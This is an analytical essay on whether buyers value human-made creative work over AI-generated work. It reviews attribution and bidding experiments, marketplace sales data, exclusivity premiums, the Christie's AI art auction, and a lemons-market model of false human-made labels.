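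Whether people liked a picture was a poor guide to whether a human or an AI had made it. AI pictures made up 55.6% of favourites, slightly more than their share of the test. Even many people who disliked AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite.

| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite was an AI picture | 47% | 60% |
| Believed their AI favourite was human | 80% | 56% |
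| Chose an AI favourite and believed it was human | 37% | 34% |
| Extra chance of judging a favourite human | 24.8 points | 16.6 points |

The people most hostile to AI art were the most accurate overall, guessing correctly 63.9% of the time. They were wrong about their AI favourites partly because they chose pictures that fooled other people too. But all the participants were readers of one blog, and the pictures were deliberately difficult, so the percentages may not apply to the public or to ordinary AI images.

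Poetry shows a similar pattern. In an experiment by Porter and Machery, 696 people rated ten poems. Five were by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. Some participants read that each poem was by a named poet, others read that each was by an AI program, and 230 got no information about authorship. According to the reanalysis by Chen and colleagues, the human label raised quality ratings by 0.81 points out of 7. Because the label named a particular poet, the poet's fame may account for some of that increase.

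The participants who got no information rated the AI poems at 5.30 and the human poems at 4.18. That gap is larger than the label effect, so a human label wouldn't have put the average human poem ahead. These participants also judged 61% of the AI poems to be human-written, compared with 55% of the human ones. Each extra point in a poem's rating made a reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written it, whether or not a person had.

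In another of Porter and Machery's experiments, people could explain their guesses. They guessed "human" 90% of the time when their explanation mentioned qualities such as beauty, emotion or meaning, but only 7% of the time when it called the poem generic, soulless or something similar. So some readers consciously treat merit as evidence of a human author, although fewer than one in ten explanations mentioned it.

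### Does the belief come first, or the liking?

Suppose 100 people look at an unlabelled picture and their answers come out like this.

| | Think a person made it | Think AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Like it | 35 | 15 |
| Don't like it | 15 | 35 |

People may like a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may believe a person made it because they already like it. A survey that records only the two answers can't show which came first. If 50 out of 100 people think a person made the picture, and 70% of them like it compared with 30% of the others, then 70% of those who like it think a person made it, compared with 30% of those who don't. Surveying 11,000 people would not separate the two explanations any better. A third factor, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, might also make people both like a picture and think it human-made. Or people may just want their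 two answers to agree.

If people like a work more because they believe a person made it, sellers of human work can make it more appealing with a trustworthy human label. But if liking a work leads people to believe a person made it, an attractive AI picture with no label will often get the goodwill they mean for human artists.

Changing the order of the questions doesn't settle the matter. The blog's readers named a favourite after guessing who had made each picture, and the poetry readers rated each poem before guessing, but the link appeared both times. Chamberlain and colleagues had earlier randomised the order for 65 people and found that it made no difference. People can form a belief about the author while reading a poem, before anyone asks, and the poetry experiment's consent form had already mentioned authorship.

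Label experiments show that belief can change liking, because the researchers assign the belief. The link between the two is stronger among people who dislike AI art, which also fits that explanation. But the link remained substantial among AI art's greatest admirers, who have less reason to enjoy a picture more because a person made it. Belief and liking may well influence and reinforce each other.

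To find out whether liking changes belief, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy a picture without changing the picture. Chen and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on mood, in which people who feel good say they are more satisfied with their lives unless someone points out why they feel good. Participants might look at unlabelled pictures while pleasant music plays. If they take their pleasure as a sign of a human maker, the music should make them guess "human" more often, and reminding them that music can lift their mood should weaken the effect. If belief causes liking and not the reverse, the reminder should make little difference. Another group would need an irrelevant reminder, such as one about screen brightness, because any interruption might change how carefully people look.

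## Whether people pay more for human-made work

On average, people like a work slightly more when they believe a person made it. Whether they also seem willing to pay more depends partly on how much money they risk by exaggerating. Survey respondents risk none, bidders in an experiment risk a few cents or pounds, and buyers pay the full price.

### A story that stops halfway

The most encouraging results for human artists come from surveys such as *Struggle Premium*, in which most respondents said they would pay more for human-made work. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared such statements with offers of real money and work.

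In an online experiment in December 2024, 654 American adults read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the first part of a story in his style, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half of the participants learned that GPT-4 had written the story, while the other half had every reason to think Brown had. The text broke off just as the professor began to answer a student's email. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out a text to read it.

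A random draw selected either money or work and set the amount required. Anyone who had offered at least that amount had to give it. The draw selected one minute of typing, and 542 people had offered at least that much.

People who believed a human wrote the story offered 18 cents on average, and the AI label lowered the average offer by 0.2 cents. Participants also offered an average of 2.3 minutes of work, with a difference of less than three seconds between the two groups. But people who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. They marked it down most on authenticity and on whether it deserved to appear in a top literary journal.

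Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing than for AI writing. Of these, 81% said this was because human writing is more meaningful, and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. The AI label lowered their ratings by half a standard deviation but made no clear difference to their offers.

Abel and Johnson take this to suggest that the biases people profess may not predict what they pay. But the experiment's margin of error allows for a fall in offers of up to 2.8 cents, or about 15%. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher also offered 4.8 cents more. At that rate, the label's effect on ratings, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations, should lower offers by only 1.3 cents. The label could have lowered offers by that much, and the experiment would probably have missed it.

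People may have been sincere even though what they said didn't match what they offered. Each of them made an offer for only one ending, but the question afterwards asked them to compare human and AI writing. A reader might offer 18 cents for either ending on its own and still pay more for Brown's if she had to choose between them.

### Games and songs

Conlon and Schwardmann found no premium for human-designed computer games either. In their third study, they directly tested whether concern for livelihoods mattered by telling some of the 549 players that the designer of a human-made game would receive whatever they bid, and others that their bid would not affect the designer's pay. Neither message made a measurable difference. The players had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of the games.

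This result also has a wide margin of error. Across the studies, labels reduced the AI games' lead by 0.8 cents, but the reported statistics are compatible with a reduction of up to roughly 7 cents, which would have eliminated the lead. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that a label may be a weak way to make buyers care about a designer, and that familiarity with a particular person might work better.

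*When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 1,248 German-speaking people who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. Without labels, listeners slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay about as much for them as for human ones. When they learned that a song came from AI, they were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. If listeners didn't actually have to pay what they offered, their offers are weaker evidence of what they would really spend.

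*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to pop listeners. In another of its experiments, with 425 people and only electronic dance music, the AI label didn't lower ratings. Fans of dance music may be used to sounds made by machines, while pop fans often follow a singer. This is a guess, but it would explain why a single premium for "human music" is hard to find.

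### Auctions of prints and mugs

A print on paper is closer to what many artists sell. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment in which students at Newcastle University would bid for small prints in groups of four. The highest bidder would win but pay only the second-highest bid.

A student's bid determines only whether she buys the print, not what she pays, as with the spinner in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Her best bid is therefore what the print is worth to her. If it is worth £4 to her and she bids £6 while her highest rival bids £5, she pays £1 more than it is worth to her. Each student bids on ten prints, but only one, drawn at random, counts, so nobody has to save money for a later round.

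*Valuing AI Art* (2024) describes a planned experiment that would start with 100 public-domain pictures by human artists and 100 made with the image generator Midjourney. The researchers would keep only pictures whose origin an online panel couldn't guess, then choose ten of each kind for which other people said they would pay similar amounts. Students would bid on these pictures, some seeing labels that say whether a human or AI made each one and others seeing no labels. Comparing the two groups' bids could show whether a human label raises bids or an AI label lowers them.

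This experiment had few bidders, which makes it hard to establish the indifference claimed in the title of its 2025 working paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. Students' average bids in the labelled groups had a standard deviation of £2.33, according to *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a follow-up study. With 60 students in each group, as planned, the auctions could reliably detect only a premium of about £1.20 or more. They could therefore have missed a premium of £1, which many artists would be very happy to get on a small print.

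Heinrich (2026) registered the follow-up in *Valuing AI Art*. It extends the first trial to a general population sample and a second product, mugs printed with haiku. The plan was to recruit 252 people for each group, enough to detect a premium of about 58p, and give each person £12 to spend. The human pictures came from art students, a university archive and a German museum. The human haiku came from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright texts, and the AI model Claude wrote the others. The researchers predicted lower bids for the AI prints and mugs than for the human-made ones.

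The auctions were due to end on 17 July 2026. A working paper by Lane, Pickard, Walker and Heinrich went online six days later, according to *A Silver Lining?* (2026), a notice from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) that shares the paper's main title. The earlier title stated a result and the new one asks a question, but this change is not evidence that bidders paid a premium or of how large any premium was.

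In the follow-up, people who see a human label bid on different pictures from those who see an AI label, and no group bids without labels. If the human-labelled prints fetch 60p more, part of the difference could be because they are nicer prints, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. The researchers planned to adjust for this using a separate panel's ratings of each picture's appeal. The laboratory study had a better check, because bids from students who saw no labels show how much the pictures themselves differ in value.

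### Why experiments can disagree

The bidding experiments differ in several ways that could change the result.

| Experiment | Object | Bidders | Most they could bid | Did each bidder see both labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and Johnson, 2024 | End of a short story | US adults | 50 cents | No |
| Lane and colleagues, 2024 | Small print | Newcastle students | About £10 to £15 | No |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026 | A minute or more of a computer game | US adults | $1 | Often, if they saw labels |
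| Follow-up auctions, 2026 | Small print or haiku mug | UK adults | £12 | No |

The end of a story is valuable mostly because it reveals what happens, and a reader finishes it in a minute, alone. A print stays on the wall, where its owner may think about who made it and visitors may ask. Abel and Johnson note that their participants decided privately, whereas some real buyers may pay extra partly to show what they value. A premium therefore seems more likely for prints than for endings. (A print can also be worth more because few other people own it, a motive that Mandel and Imas examined in a separate auction.)

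The mugs could hide a premium for human-written haiku, because a mug is useful whoever wrote the haiku on it. If a bidder offers £4 for the mug and £1 for the haiku, a 30% premium on the haiku adds only 30p. That is about half the smallest difference the follow-up auctions could reliably detect.

The premium for human-made work may differ between commercial art and art that people buy for themselves. Prisse (2026) published data in *The Creativity of AI* that could help to test this. Participants graded and then bid for charcoal drawings of animals, watercolour landscapes and minimalist logos, and for AI pictures derived from them. If people care about human authorship because art expresses something, the premium should be smallest for the logos.

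The choice of bidders matters because artists don't need to sell to an average person. Suppose one person in ten would pay £5 extra for a human-made print and the rest would pay nothing extra. The average premium would be 50p, too small for the follow-up auctions to detect reliably, yet those few people may be most of an artist's customers. The researchers also planned to compare the whole spread of bids, but with about 250 people per group, that test could easily miss a difference confined to a tenth of them.

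Low prices can also make a premium hard to detect. An extra 15% adds less than 3 cents to an 18-cent ending, and few people fine-tune an offer that closely. Abel and Johnson's participants also made their offers with a slider that started at a middle value, which may have pulled the two groups' offers closer together. The same 15% would add £75 to a £500 painting, but results from an 18-cent ending don't establish that buyers would pay it, because people may be more generous with pennies than with hundreds of pounds.

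Finally, people may value human work more when they see it next to AI work, as they do in many ratings experiments. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that studies of AI art contradict each other partly because only some of them show the two together. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a related pattern with text, which researchers call the "Replicant Effect": people penalise writing they think is AI-generated when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work.

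If so, the print auctions may understate the premium in a shop that displays both kinds of print. But comparison alone can't be enough to produce a premium, because Conlon and Schwardmann's players often bid for labeled human and AI games one after the other and still didn't pay more for the human ones.

### Evidence from online marketplaces

Real purchases are the hardest evidence to fake, but they rarely isolate the effect of who made something, because human and AI products usually also differ in quality, price and age. Goldberg and Lam studied a stock image library where prices were equal, and found that pictures labelled as AI-made sold about as readily as conventional ones.

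CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that architects, video producers and game designers use, looks like a counterexample. In *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, an article for Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) reported that AI-generated models made up one in six uploads between June 2025 and May 2026, but only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue. These figures imply that the average AI-generated model sold for about 42% of the price of the average human-made one.

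Comparing AI's share of sales with its share of uploads probably exaggerates buyers' reluctance, because buyers choose from the whole catalogue. CGTrader has more than two million models for sale and has accepted AI models for only about a year, so most of the catalogue is older human work. Suppose designers uploaded 300,000 models in that year, 50,000 of them AI-generated. AI models would then make up 2.5% of a catalogue of two million, and buyers with no preference would give them about a 2.6% share of sales. The real number of uploads could be higher or lower.

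The low prices probably reflect quality rather than a preference for human makers. In CGTrader's report, 20% of customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while only 5% had tried one that worked well. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that buyers want very high quality and therefore tend to choose human-made models "at least at this point." An architect who rejects an AI model of a staircase because it is badly built may buy one once it is good enough.

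Apps show a similar pattern. Dennis Zhang, a business professor at Washington University in St. Louis, estimates that by April 2026, AI coding agents had raised the number of new smartphone apps by about 160%. Over the same period, fewer apps gained more than ten reviews. He told Rogelberg that the finding isn't causal and that inexperienced developers may be making worse apps. The newest apps may also have had less time to collect reviews.

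The video game shop Steam offers a better test because buyers can see a label. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has required developers to disclose their use of AI, and more than 10,000 games carried the notice by February 2026. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of these games than in those of comparable games without the notice. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), a close reading of 600 reviews, found that players take generative AI as a sign that a developer invested little in a game. This inference resembles the effort heuristic in experiments with paintings and stories.

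However, games that disclose AI use don't seem to get worse ratings overall. In a sample checked by Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, the median game with an AI notice had 85.9% positive reviews, which is about typical for Steam. Both authors co-founded AI companies, but the ratings data are public.

These results are compatible, because a few angry reviews can mention AI without lowering a game's rating much. But both rely on reviews, which come largely from players who were willing to buy an AI-assisted game or missed the notice. Someone who sees the notice and decides not to buy the game is unlikely to review it. Because the notice covers games in which people did most of the work, the results are also weak evidence about demand for games made entirely by AI.

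Sales figures from around January 2024 would be more informative. Researchers could compare games already on sale that then had to add an AI notice with similar games that did not. If the notice alone put buyers off, sales of the first group should have fallen relative to the second, even though the games had not changed. Developers might have changed their prices at the same time, but researchers could check that.

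### Whether a premium would last

None of these experiments followed the same buyers over time, so any trend has to be inferred by comparing different people in different years, usually with different products.

The research by Friedrichsen and colleagues covers the longest period. In their surveys from 2018 and 2021, before most people had heard of generative AI, a majority of respondents were not averse to AI music. In a 2024 experiment, the AI label lowered what pop listeners would pay. Resistance may have grown, but respondents gave opinions in the earlier surveys, while participants in the 2024 experiment heard songs. Their other 2024 experiment found no penalty. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in August 2026, according to Pew Research Center polls that Rogelberg cites, but those figures don't measure what people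 would pay for art.

The incentivised bids show no obvious trend over time. The premium was close to zero for stories in late 2024 and for games in mid-2026, with wide margins of error both times. The print auctions of 2024 and 2026 come closest to a repeated test because they used the same kind of object and bidding rules. But the 2024 bidders were students, while the 2026 auction used a general sample and new pictures. Comparing the students with adults of similar age in the 2026 sample would reduce the problem of different samples.

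Age differences might indicate future attitudes if today's young people keep theirs. Older people show a stronger bias against AI when rating pictures. But when people offered money, Abel and Johnson found almost no difference between those under 45 and those 45 or older in how the AI label affected the amount. The estimated gap was 0.15 cents on an average offer of 18 cents, with a margin of error of about 5 cents either way, so the study could have missed even a large difference between the generations.

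The evidence on repeated exposure is equally limited. Abel and Johnson's participants responded similarly to the label whether or not they followed AI news closely, which is weak evidence against the idea that only novelty matters. In Conlon and Schwardmann's first study, 83% of participants already used AI tools, and players showed no premium for human designs. But people who use AI a lot may have been comfortable with it from the start.

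Researchers could test directly whether the premium for human-made work lasts by inviting the same few hundred people to bid for labelled prints every six months. Because AI pictures keep improving, a second group would need to bid without labels. Suppose bidders offer £5 for a human print and £4 for an AI print in the first year, and £5 for each three years later. The premium may have disappeared, or people may value human authorship as much as before while the AI pictures have become £1 more attractive. If unlabelled bids for the AI prints also rise by £1, the second explanation is right, and the premium has survived even though people no longer bid more for the human print.

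## Exclusivity, status and the art auction market

In most of the bidding experiments, many other people could have the same story, song or game. Art collectors often pay for something others can't have. Some buyers will pay more for a painter's only canvas of a picture than for one of 500 identical prints, even if they would enjoy the picture just as much either way.

An exclusivity premium is the extra money buyers pay because others cannot have the same thing. It differs from a provenance premium, which depends on who made the work, and from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price itself attracts buyers. A single auction price can reflect all three, plus the hope of reselling at a profit.

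### Why rarity and price can matter in themselves

Thorstein Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) compares a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth $10 to $20, with a machine-made aluminium one, worth 10 to 20 cents, that may be just as useful. Veblen thought that much of the silver spoon's beauty was its owner's pleasure in its cost. He guessed that her enjoyment would fall by 80% or 90% if she learned that it was a clever machine-made imitation, even though only an expert could see the difference. But she would have learned both that a machine made the spoon and that it was cheap, and someone who finds out that AI generated the picture on her wall also learns both things about the picture.

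The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth can't satisfy everyone's demand for positional goods, just as nobody in a crowd sees better if everyone stands on tiptoe. McGurk and Khachaturov apply this to AI, arguing that once generated work is abundant, credible evidence of a human maker becomes a positional good. Their claim seems too strong. Human drawings may become a small share of all pictures, but AI doesn't stop anyone from drawing, and anyone who wants a human-made drawing can still commission one for a modest fee. Work by a particular sought-after artist is much scarcer.

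In the 1930s the German critic Walter Benjamin used the word "aura" for what even a perfect copy of an artwork lacks, including the original's presence in one place and its history. He thought it made no sense to ask which print from a photographic negative was the authentic one. Dealers have since still made photographs exclusive by selling them in numbered editions and promising not to print more.

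NFTs do something similar for digital files. An NFT is an entry in a shared online database, called a blockchain, that names one owner of a picture anyone can copy. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, asks why people pay vast sums for something others can apparently have for free. They may be paying partly for official ownership, which others can't copy.

### Telling the three motives apart

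Researchers could separate the motives by selling the same print and changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What higher demand would show |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers learn that a person made it, not AI | Number of copies, price | Provenance premium |
| The seller makes one copy instead of 500 | Maker, price | Exclusivity premium |
| The price rises from $100 to $300 | Maker, number of copies | Veblen effect, or one of two other causes |

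The last test is the hardest to interpret because buyers may take a high price as a sign of quality, but a high price also shuts out poorer admirers, which can make the print more exclusive. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, show that this exclusion alone could make demand rise with price. Suppose two rich collectors and two poorer ones would buy a print at $90. At $110, the poorer two can't afford it, but three more rich collectors now want it because they know that others want it and can't have it. Sales rise from four to five.

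A seller could rule out both problems by charging everybody $100 for the print and including a certificate to hang beside it that shows a list price of either $100 or $300. The seller would tell the buyers, but not their guests, that a coin toss had decided the list price. The list price would then be unrelated to quality and would not exclude anyone. If more people bought the print with the $300 certificate, they probably wanted to look as if they had paid a lot.

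### Bidding more when others are shut out

Imas and Madarász tested the exclusivity motive in four experiments. In the first, 118 people from a university pool could bid up to $15 for a custom T-shirt that was hard to get elsewhere. There were enough shirts for everyone, and a random draw set the price, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to exclude one to three people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 when some people could not.

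This is the basis for Imas's claim in *What will be scarce?* that willingness to pay "roughly doubled." The average rose less, by $1.69 or nearly 50%. In the second experiment, 274 people bid in groups of four, six or eight, and the highest bidder in each group got a shirt. Barring two people at random from a group of six raised the others' bids about twice as much as adding two bidders to a group of four. A gallery that turns some collectors away may therefore get higher prices from the rest.

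The other two experiments took place online and used a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In one, 100 people each made two bids, one that applied if everyone could buy the print and one that applied if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median bid was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second, and the average rose by 91 cents. (Imas's essay describes the increase in the median, too, as nearly a doubling, but it is 50%.) When only 60 people could buy the print, 53% of participants bid more and 22% bid less.

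Since each person made both bids, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The remaining experiment is harder to explain that way. Each participant made three bids for the print, knowing that one, two or three other people might be excluded. Among roughly 150 participants who knew that these others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 as the number who might be excluded rose from one to three. Bids showed no clear change in a similar group who knew that the others wanted it no more than they did.

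Imas and Madarász's model predicts this difference. It puts the value of a work to its owner at

v + α (u − v)

where v is what the work is worth to her for its own sake, u is what it is worth to the keenest person who can't have it, and α is a number from 0 to 1 for how much she enjoys having what others want. If u is smaller than v, the second term is zero. Suppose a print is worth $40 to a collector, somebody who can't have it would value it at $100, and α is 0.5. Owning it is then worth $70 to her. If the keenest person without one values it at only $30, it stays at $40.

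Rarity alone therefore isn't enough to earn an exclusivity premium. An unknown painter's canvas is as unique as a Renoir, but its sale doesn't leave a crowd of disappointed bidders. If the model is right, the premium goes mostly to artists who are already in demand and gives the others little protection from AI.

### One copy by a person, one copy by AI

For their 2026 working paper *Art and the Machine*, Graelin Mandel and Imas had people bid for physical art prints that differed in how much AI had supposedly contributed and in whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and that of AI-generated prints by 21%, according to Imas's essay.

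If a human-made print and an AI-generated one would each sell for $10 as one of many copies, they would sell for $14.40 and $12.10 if each were the only copy, making the human print worth 19% more. A premium for human provenance that is too small to notice in mass-produced work could therefore become noticeable in unique work. This may be one reason Abel and Johnson found no premium for a story ending that anybody could read, and Conlon and Schwardmann found none for computer games.

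Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work seem reproducible however few copies exist. Bidders may have doubted that an AI print would remain the only one, since somebody could generate a nearly identical picture the next day. But another explanation follows from his model with Madarász. If bidders assume that other people don't much want AI prints, keeping those people from having one adds little to its value. Researchers could test this by telling bidders how much others had offered for each print. If the gap between 44% and 21% shrank when others' offers were equally high for both kinds of print, that would support the second explanation.

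Mandel and Imas also found that even minimal AI involvement lowered a work's value disproportionately. McGurk and Khachaturov, who summarise this result, compare it to contamination. An illustrator's picture could therefore lose much of the same value whether she used AI only to tidy up the background or to generate the whole image. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with prize-winning stories, readers marked down AI-assisted writing as much as writing they attributed entirely to AI.

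For most artists who sell prints, a 44% premium is too small to make exclusivity worthwhile. A print that sells for $50 as one of many copies would sell for $72 as the only copy, but two ordinary copies would bring in $100 before printing costs. A painter who needs a month for each canvas can't sell more copies instead, so any exclusivity premium is extra income for her. Limited editions make more sense for famous artists, whose premium may be many times larger than one measured in an experiment with small sums.

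### The AI auction at Christie's

Real auctions involve much more money, but the works sold differ in maker, kind of object and rarity all at once. From 20 February to 5 March 2025, Christie's held *Augmented Intelligence*, its first auction devoted to AI art. About 6,500 people, including many artists, signed an open letter asking Christie's to cancel the sale. They objected that AI companies train their models on artists' work without permission, which they called "mass theft."

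*Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) reports that the auction went ahead and raised $728,784. Of the 34 lots, 28 sold and six had no reported bid. The published prices include Christie's 26% fee but Christie's estimates do not, so comparing them directly makes the sale look more successful than it was. The prices in the table exclude the fee.

| Artist | Estimate | Winning bid before the fee |
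|---|---|---|
| Refik Anadol | $150,000–200,000 | $220,000 |
| Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst | $70,000–90,000 | $75,000 |
| Grimes and three collaborators | $40,000–60,000 | $20,000 |
| Keke | $15,000–20,000 | $17,000 |
| Harold Cohen | $10,000–15,000 | $9,000 |
| Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler | $15,000–20,000 | $8,000 |
| Amelia Winger-Bearskin | $5,000–7,000 | $600 |
| Botto | $20,000–30,000 | None reported |

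Leaving out one lot whose estimate started at $100, 14 of the 27 works that sold went for less than their low estimate. The petition didn't necessarily put bidders off. Christie's may have set its estimates too high, and the controversy may have attracted buyers by publicising the sale.

### A machine's work or an artist's?

As van Heerden points out, Christie's followed its usual layout and headed the typical lot with the artist's name and year of birth. It did not present the works mainly as the output of machines. Most lots included an NFT, but many also came with a physical object, such as an oil painting, a tapestry or a sculpture. Unlike a file from an image generator, these objects were unique.

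The artist seems to have mattered far more to the price than the use of AI. AI was the theme of the whole sale, yet the highest winning bid was 367 times the lowest. Anadol, whose work drew the highest bid, had already shown at the World Economic Forum in Davos and at other prominent events. But a famous name didn't guarantee a good price. Cohen, a pioneer of computer art whose work had been shown at Tate Modern, fell short of his low estimate, and the pop musician Grimes and her collaborators got half of theirs.

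Two of the lots were credited to AI artists rather than people. The lot by Botto, an AI project whose pictures the public votes on, drew no reported bid. The lot by Keke, which its developer describes as an artist in its own right, sold within its estimate. However, a group of British painters had turned Keke's image into an oil and acrylic painting by hand, so the buyer may have been paying for their brushwork.

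The petition's complaint about training data didn't apply to every lot. Crespo and Ridler used photographs they had taken themselves in South America, and their work still sold for about half its low estimate. Using their own photographs evidently wasn't enough to attract strong bidding, though one lot can't show that collectors are indifferent to how artists obtain their data.

Comparing AI and non-AI works by the same artist, of similar size and date, would be more informative. If Mandel and Imas's result applies to collectors, even works with a little AI involvement should sell for noticeably less. The price gap could be smaller at an AI art auction, because people who dislike AI art probably stay away.

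The most expensive work credited to a machine also had a named artist. In November 2024, Sotheby's sold a portrait of the computing pioneer Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot built to look like a woman, for $1.08 million, more than the whole Christie's auction raised. Ai-Da gives interviews and draws in front of audiences, and van Heerden argues that fitting the familiar image of an artist in this way helped the portrait sell.

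Imas argues in *Someday we will all be artists* that art buyers want to know the life and process behind a work as well as the work itself. Ai-Da's makers supplied a version of that story without a human life behind it. The buyer may also have paid a premium for exclusivity, since only one work can be the first by a humanoid robot to sell at a major auction. Later works by Ai-Da couldn't earn that premium in the same way.

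Two determined bidders are enough to produce a price like this, so it is weak evidence of wider demand for robot art. At the Christie's sale, a robot painted a canvas by Alexander Reben in public, adding one square inch for every $100 bid. The high estimate was $1,728,000, enough for 17,280 square inches. Bidding stopped at $6,500, which paid for 65 square inches, or 0.4% of the canvas.

AI art is also a tiny part of the trade. The Christie's sale and the Turing portrait together brought in about $1.8 million. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, published in 2023, gives a conservative estimate of $65 billion for the art market. The annual report by the fair Art Basel and the bank UBS put sales in 2024 at $57.5 billion, 12% less than the year before. The two AI sales equal about $1 for every $32,000 of the 2024 total, so collectors switching to AI art can't explain much of the decline.

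### How many artists a status market can support

The money at the Christie's sale went to very few artists. Anadol's work accounted for 38% of the total and the top five lots for 70%, while the cheaper half of the works that sold brought in only 10%.

Before fees, the winning bids came to $578,400, enough to pay 14 people $40,000 each. Only three lots reached $40,000. Herndon and Dryhurst would have had to share the proceeds of one, and Charles Csuri, who made another, had died in 2022, so Anadol was the only living artist who could have made $40,000 from a single lot without sharing it. Artists don't live on one auction a year, and the seller may be a collector, in which case the artist gets little or nothing. But Christie's had chosen artists with some reputation, and most artists never have a work in such a sale, so incomes across the whole profession are probably even more unequal than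 these bids.

The exclusivity motive helps explain this concentration. A collector gains most from owning what many others want, so demand centers on a few artists. If twice as many people become painters, there is still only one most wanted painter. She can't meet the demand by painting much more, because that would make each canvas less exclusive.

Much of the money in the art auction market doesn't reach living artists. *Unlimited Editions* notes that work by dead artists is famously the most expensive, and that the number of Renoirs is limited. The supply of an artist's work stops growing when they die, and no living painter can guarantee that. When a collector pays millions for a Renoir, the money goes to its previous owner and the auction house.

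Higher spending on art would therefore create fewer livelihoods than it would if artists shared the money equally. Suppose collectors in a city spend $2 million a year on work by local artists. Shared equally, it would support 50 artists at $40,000 each. If the top five take 70%, the remaining $600,000 supports at most 15 more, so at most 20 artists make a living. If spending doubles and the top five keep their share, that limit rises to 35, compared with 100 under equal sharing.

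McGurk and Khachaturov expect a similar pattern for human-made work in general, with high prices but few jobs. They predict that the main private buyers will be people who have grown rich from AI, because others will be earning less from their own work. Imas is more hopeful about employment, but his reasoning depends more on workers such as nurses, teachers and baristas than on art. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that performers and art are "kind of red herrings" in his argument.

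Status markets can also be local. Imas and Madarász point out that people compare themselves mainly with those around them, such as siblings, colleagues and classmates. A potter whose bowls always sell out at the village market can earn an exclusivity premium from neighbours who have never heard of Anadol. Thousands of villages could each support such a potter, at much lower prices than those at Christie's. That becomes less likely if buyers compare their bowls with those they see online, where the same few potters can be famous everywhere.

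## Proving that a person made a work

A maker can charge more for human-made work only if buyers believe that she made it. Few buyers can check this by looking, since people do only slightly better than chance at telling good AI pictures from human ones. Sellers who pass off AI work as human therefore harm honest makers as well as buyers.

### How false claims drive out human makers

The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in a 1970 paper about used cars. A seller knows whether her car is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer only what an average car is worth, which is too little for the owners of the best cars, so they take them off the market. The average quality of the cars for sale then drops, and buyers offer even less.

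Suppose buyers value a human painting at $100 and an AI painting at $40, and a human painting costs its maker $70 in time and materials. Every painting on sale carries the label "human-made", but only a share s of the labels are true. Buyers who know s but can't tell the paintings apart will pay

100s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 60s

If every "human-made" label is true, a painting sells for $100 and the painter makes a $30 profit. If 80% of the labels are true, the price falls to $88 and her profit to $18. If half are true, the price is $70 and she breaks even. Below that, she would lose money on every painting, so she stops. Buyers who would have paid $100 for a human painting can then buy only AI paintings, at $40.

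When painters have different costs, they leave the market one after another. In the table, five painters with costs of $55, $60, $65, $80 and $90 each offer one painting, and five falsely labelled AI paintings are also for sale.

| Human paintings | AI paintings | Price | Painters who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $70.00 | Those with costs of $80 and $90 |
| 3 | 5 | $62.50 | The one with costs of $65 |
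| 2 | 5 | $57.14 | The one with costs of $60 |
| 1 | 5 | $50.00 | The one with costs of $55 |
| 0 | 5 | $40.00 | |

All five painters would have made a profit at $100. But even perfect proof of who made each painting might not keep them all in business, because they also compete with honest AI sellers. If a buyer has space for one picture and can get $40 worth of enjoyment from an openly labelled AI painting that costs almost nothing, she will pay at most $60 for a human painting, even if she is certain a person made it. The three painters with higher costs would then still go out of business.

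### Lemons in the art market

*EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion* (De Cooman, 2025) applies Akerlof's "lemons" argument to art. A lemon in the art market can be beautiful, because much of a work's price depends on its origin. Leonardo da Vinci's *Salvator Mundi* sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a pupil's copy, and for $450.3 million in 2017 after experts attributed it to Leonardo. De Cooman argues that the attribution raised the painting's price without changing its beauty, although restorers also removed old overpainting between the two sales.

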